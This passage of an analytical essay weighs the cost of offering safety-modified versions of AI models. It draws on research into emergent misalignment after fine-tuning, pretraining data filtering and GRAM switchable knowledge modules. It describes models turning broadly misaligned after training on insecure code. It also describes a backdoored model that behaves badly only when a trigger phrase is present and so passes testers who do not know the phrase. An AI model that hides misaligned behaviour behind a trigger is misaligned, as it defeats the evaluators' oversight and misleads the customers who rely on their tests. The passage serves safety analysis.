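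Stopping training early is a promising way to prevent the effect, because models usually learn the intended task before the wider problem appears. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, this avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points to another method. It identified a pattern of internal activity that was already present before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed this pattern throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to a model they hadn't fine-tuned, the rate rose to as much as 45.4%.

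Few buyers will ask for insecure code, and these experiments don't show that every custom model goes wrong. Betley and colleagues also tested a model trained to comply with harmful requests, which is closer to what a buyer who wants fewer refusals would get. It was much less likely than the insecure-code models to give hostile answers to ordinary questions.

This mainly affects F, the cost of a separate version. Training on 6,000 examples costs little, but the vendor then has to repeat a broad safety assessment, preferably at several points during training, and compare the result with a copy trained on harmless data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the effect can appear even when researchers train only a tiny add-on to the weights, so even a small change calls for the broad assessment.

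In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions when the phrase was present, and seemed normal otherwise. Training can therefore confine a behaviour to requests that carry a particular marker, so one set of weights could behave differently for one customer. But a tester who doesn't know the marker would probably pass the model as safe.

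### Removing knowledge before the model learns it

Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is the clearest way to make a safety change that reaches every product built on the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge when trained on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering doesn't replace controls on search tools.

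Refusals are easier to undo than filtering, because the knowledge stays in the weights. But filtering takes the knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it. Knowledge about making vaccines overlaps with knowledge about making weapons, so L can be high. Vetted access raises L further. Anthropic lets approved scientists use Mythos for advanced biology, and it would lose that product if it filtered the same biology out of the weights Mythos and Fable share.

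A developer can also choose not to teach a skill in later training. Anthropic says it "intentionally avoided" training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, in a passage quoted by software developer Simon Willison. That choice affects everyone who uses Opus 5. The model still got better at these tasks as its general ability improved. Anthropic says the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

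To give some customers a filtered model and others a complete one, a vendor has so far needed a separate pretraining run for each. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way to get several versions from one run. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to each layer of a model, one for each sensitive subject. It works as follows:

1. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module always updates. In their main experiment, the shared part of the model updated only half of the time, so much of the specialised knowledge collected in the module.
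2. When the model trains on general text, the shared part always updates. In a fifth of these batches, GRAM also turns on one random module, so that the model learns to work with or without it.
3. After training, the operator can turn the virology module on for approved laboratories and off for everyone else.

The researchers used GRAM to train an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM came close to matching five separately filtered models in what it kept and removed, with a fifth of the training computation. Its four modules, one for each special subject, can in principle produce 16 combinations.

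GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. The researchers scored each model by how much ordinary training it would take to perform equally well on a subject, so a score of 0.6 means 60% of a normal run. With only half the data labelled, the score for subjects the model was supposed to lack was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Filtering leaves unlabelled dangerous papers in the training data, but GRAM seems to direct much of what the model learns from them into the right module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which tested a related method, also found a better trade-off than filtering, though the method required some extra computation.

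If switchable modules work for leading models, they could greatly reduce the spread of safety requirements. The vendor could restrict a subject for one buyer and leave it available to the rest without paying for a second pretraining run. The buyer would still have to ask before pretraining, and the vendor would have to choose a module that matched the requirement.

Testing would then be a larger share of the cost. For every combination it sells, the vendor would need to check that the remaining abilities work and that attackers can't easily recover the missing ones. Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker only about half a million tokens for retraining, and they expect an attacker with more resources could partly restore the knowledge. A module that is only switched off stays in the weights, and turning it back on restores the ability, so the vendor must control the servers or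 delete the module before handing over the model.

The separation held up as models grew to 5 billion parameters, the largest size tested. It is unclear whether it would survive post-training, which every commercial model goes through before customers use it. Some knowledge may also be too closely connected to useful subjects for any module to separate.
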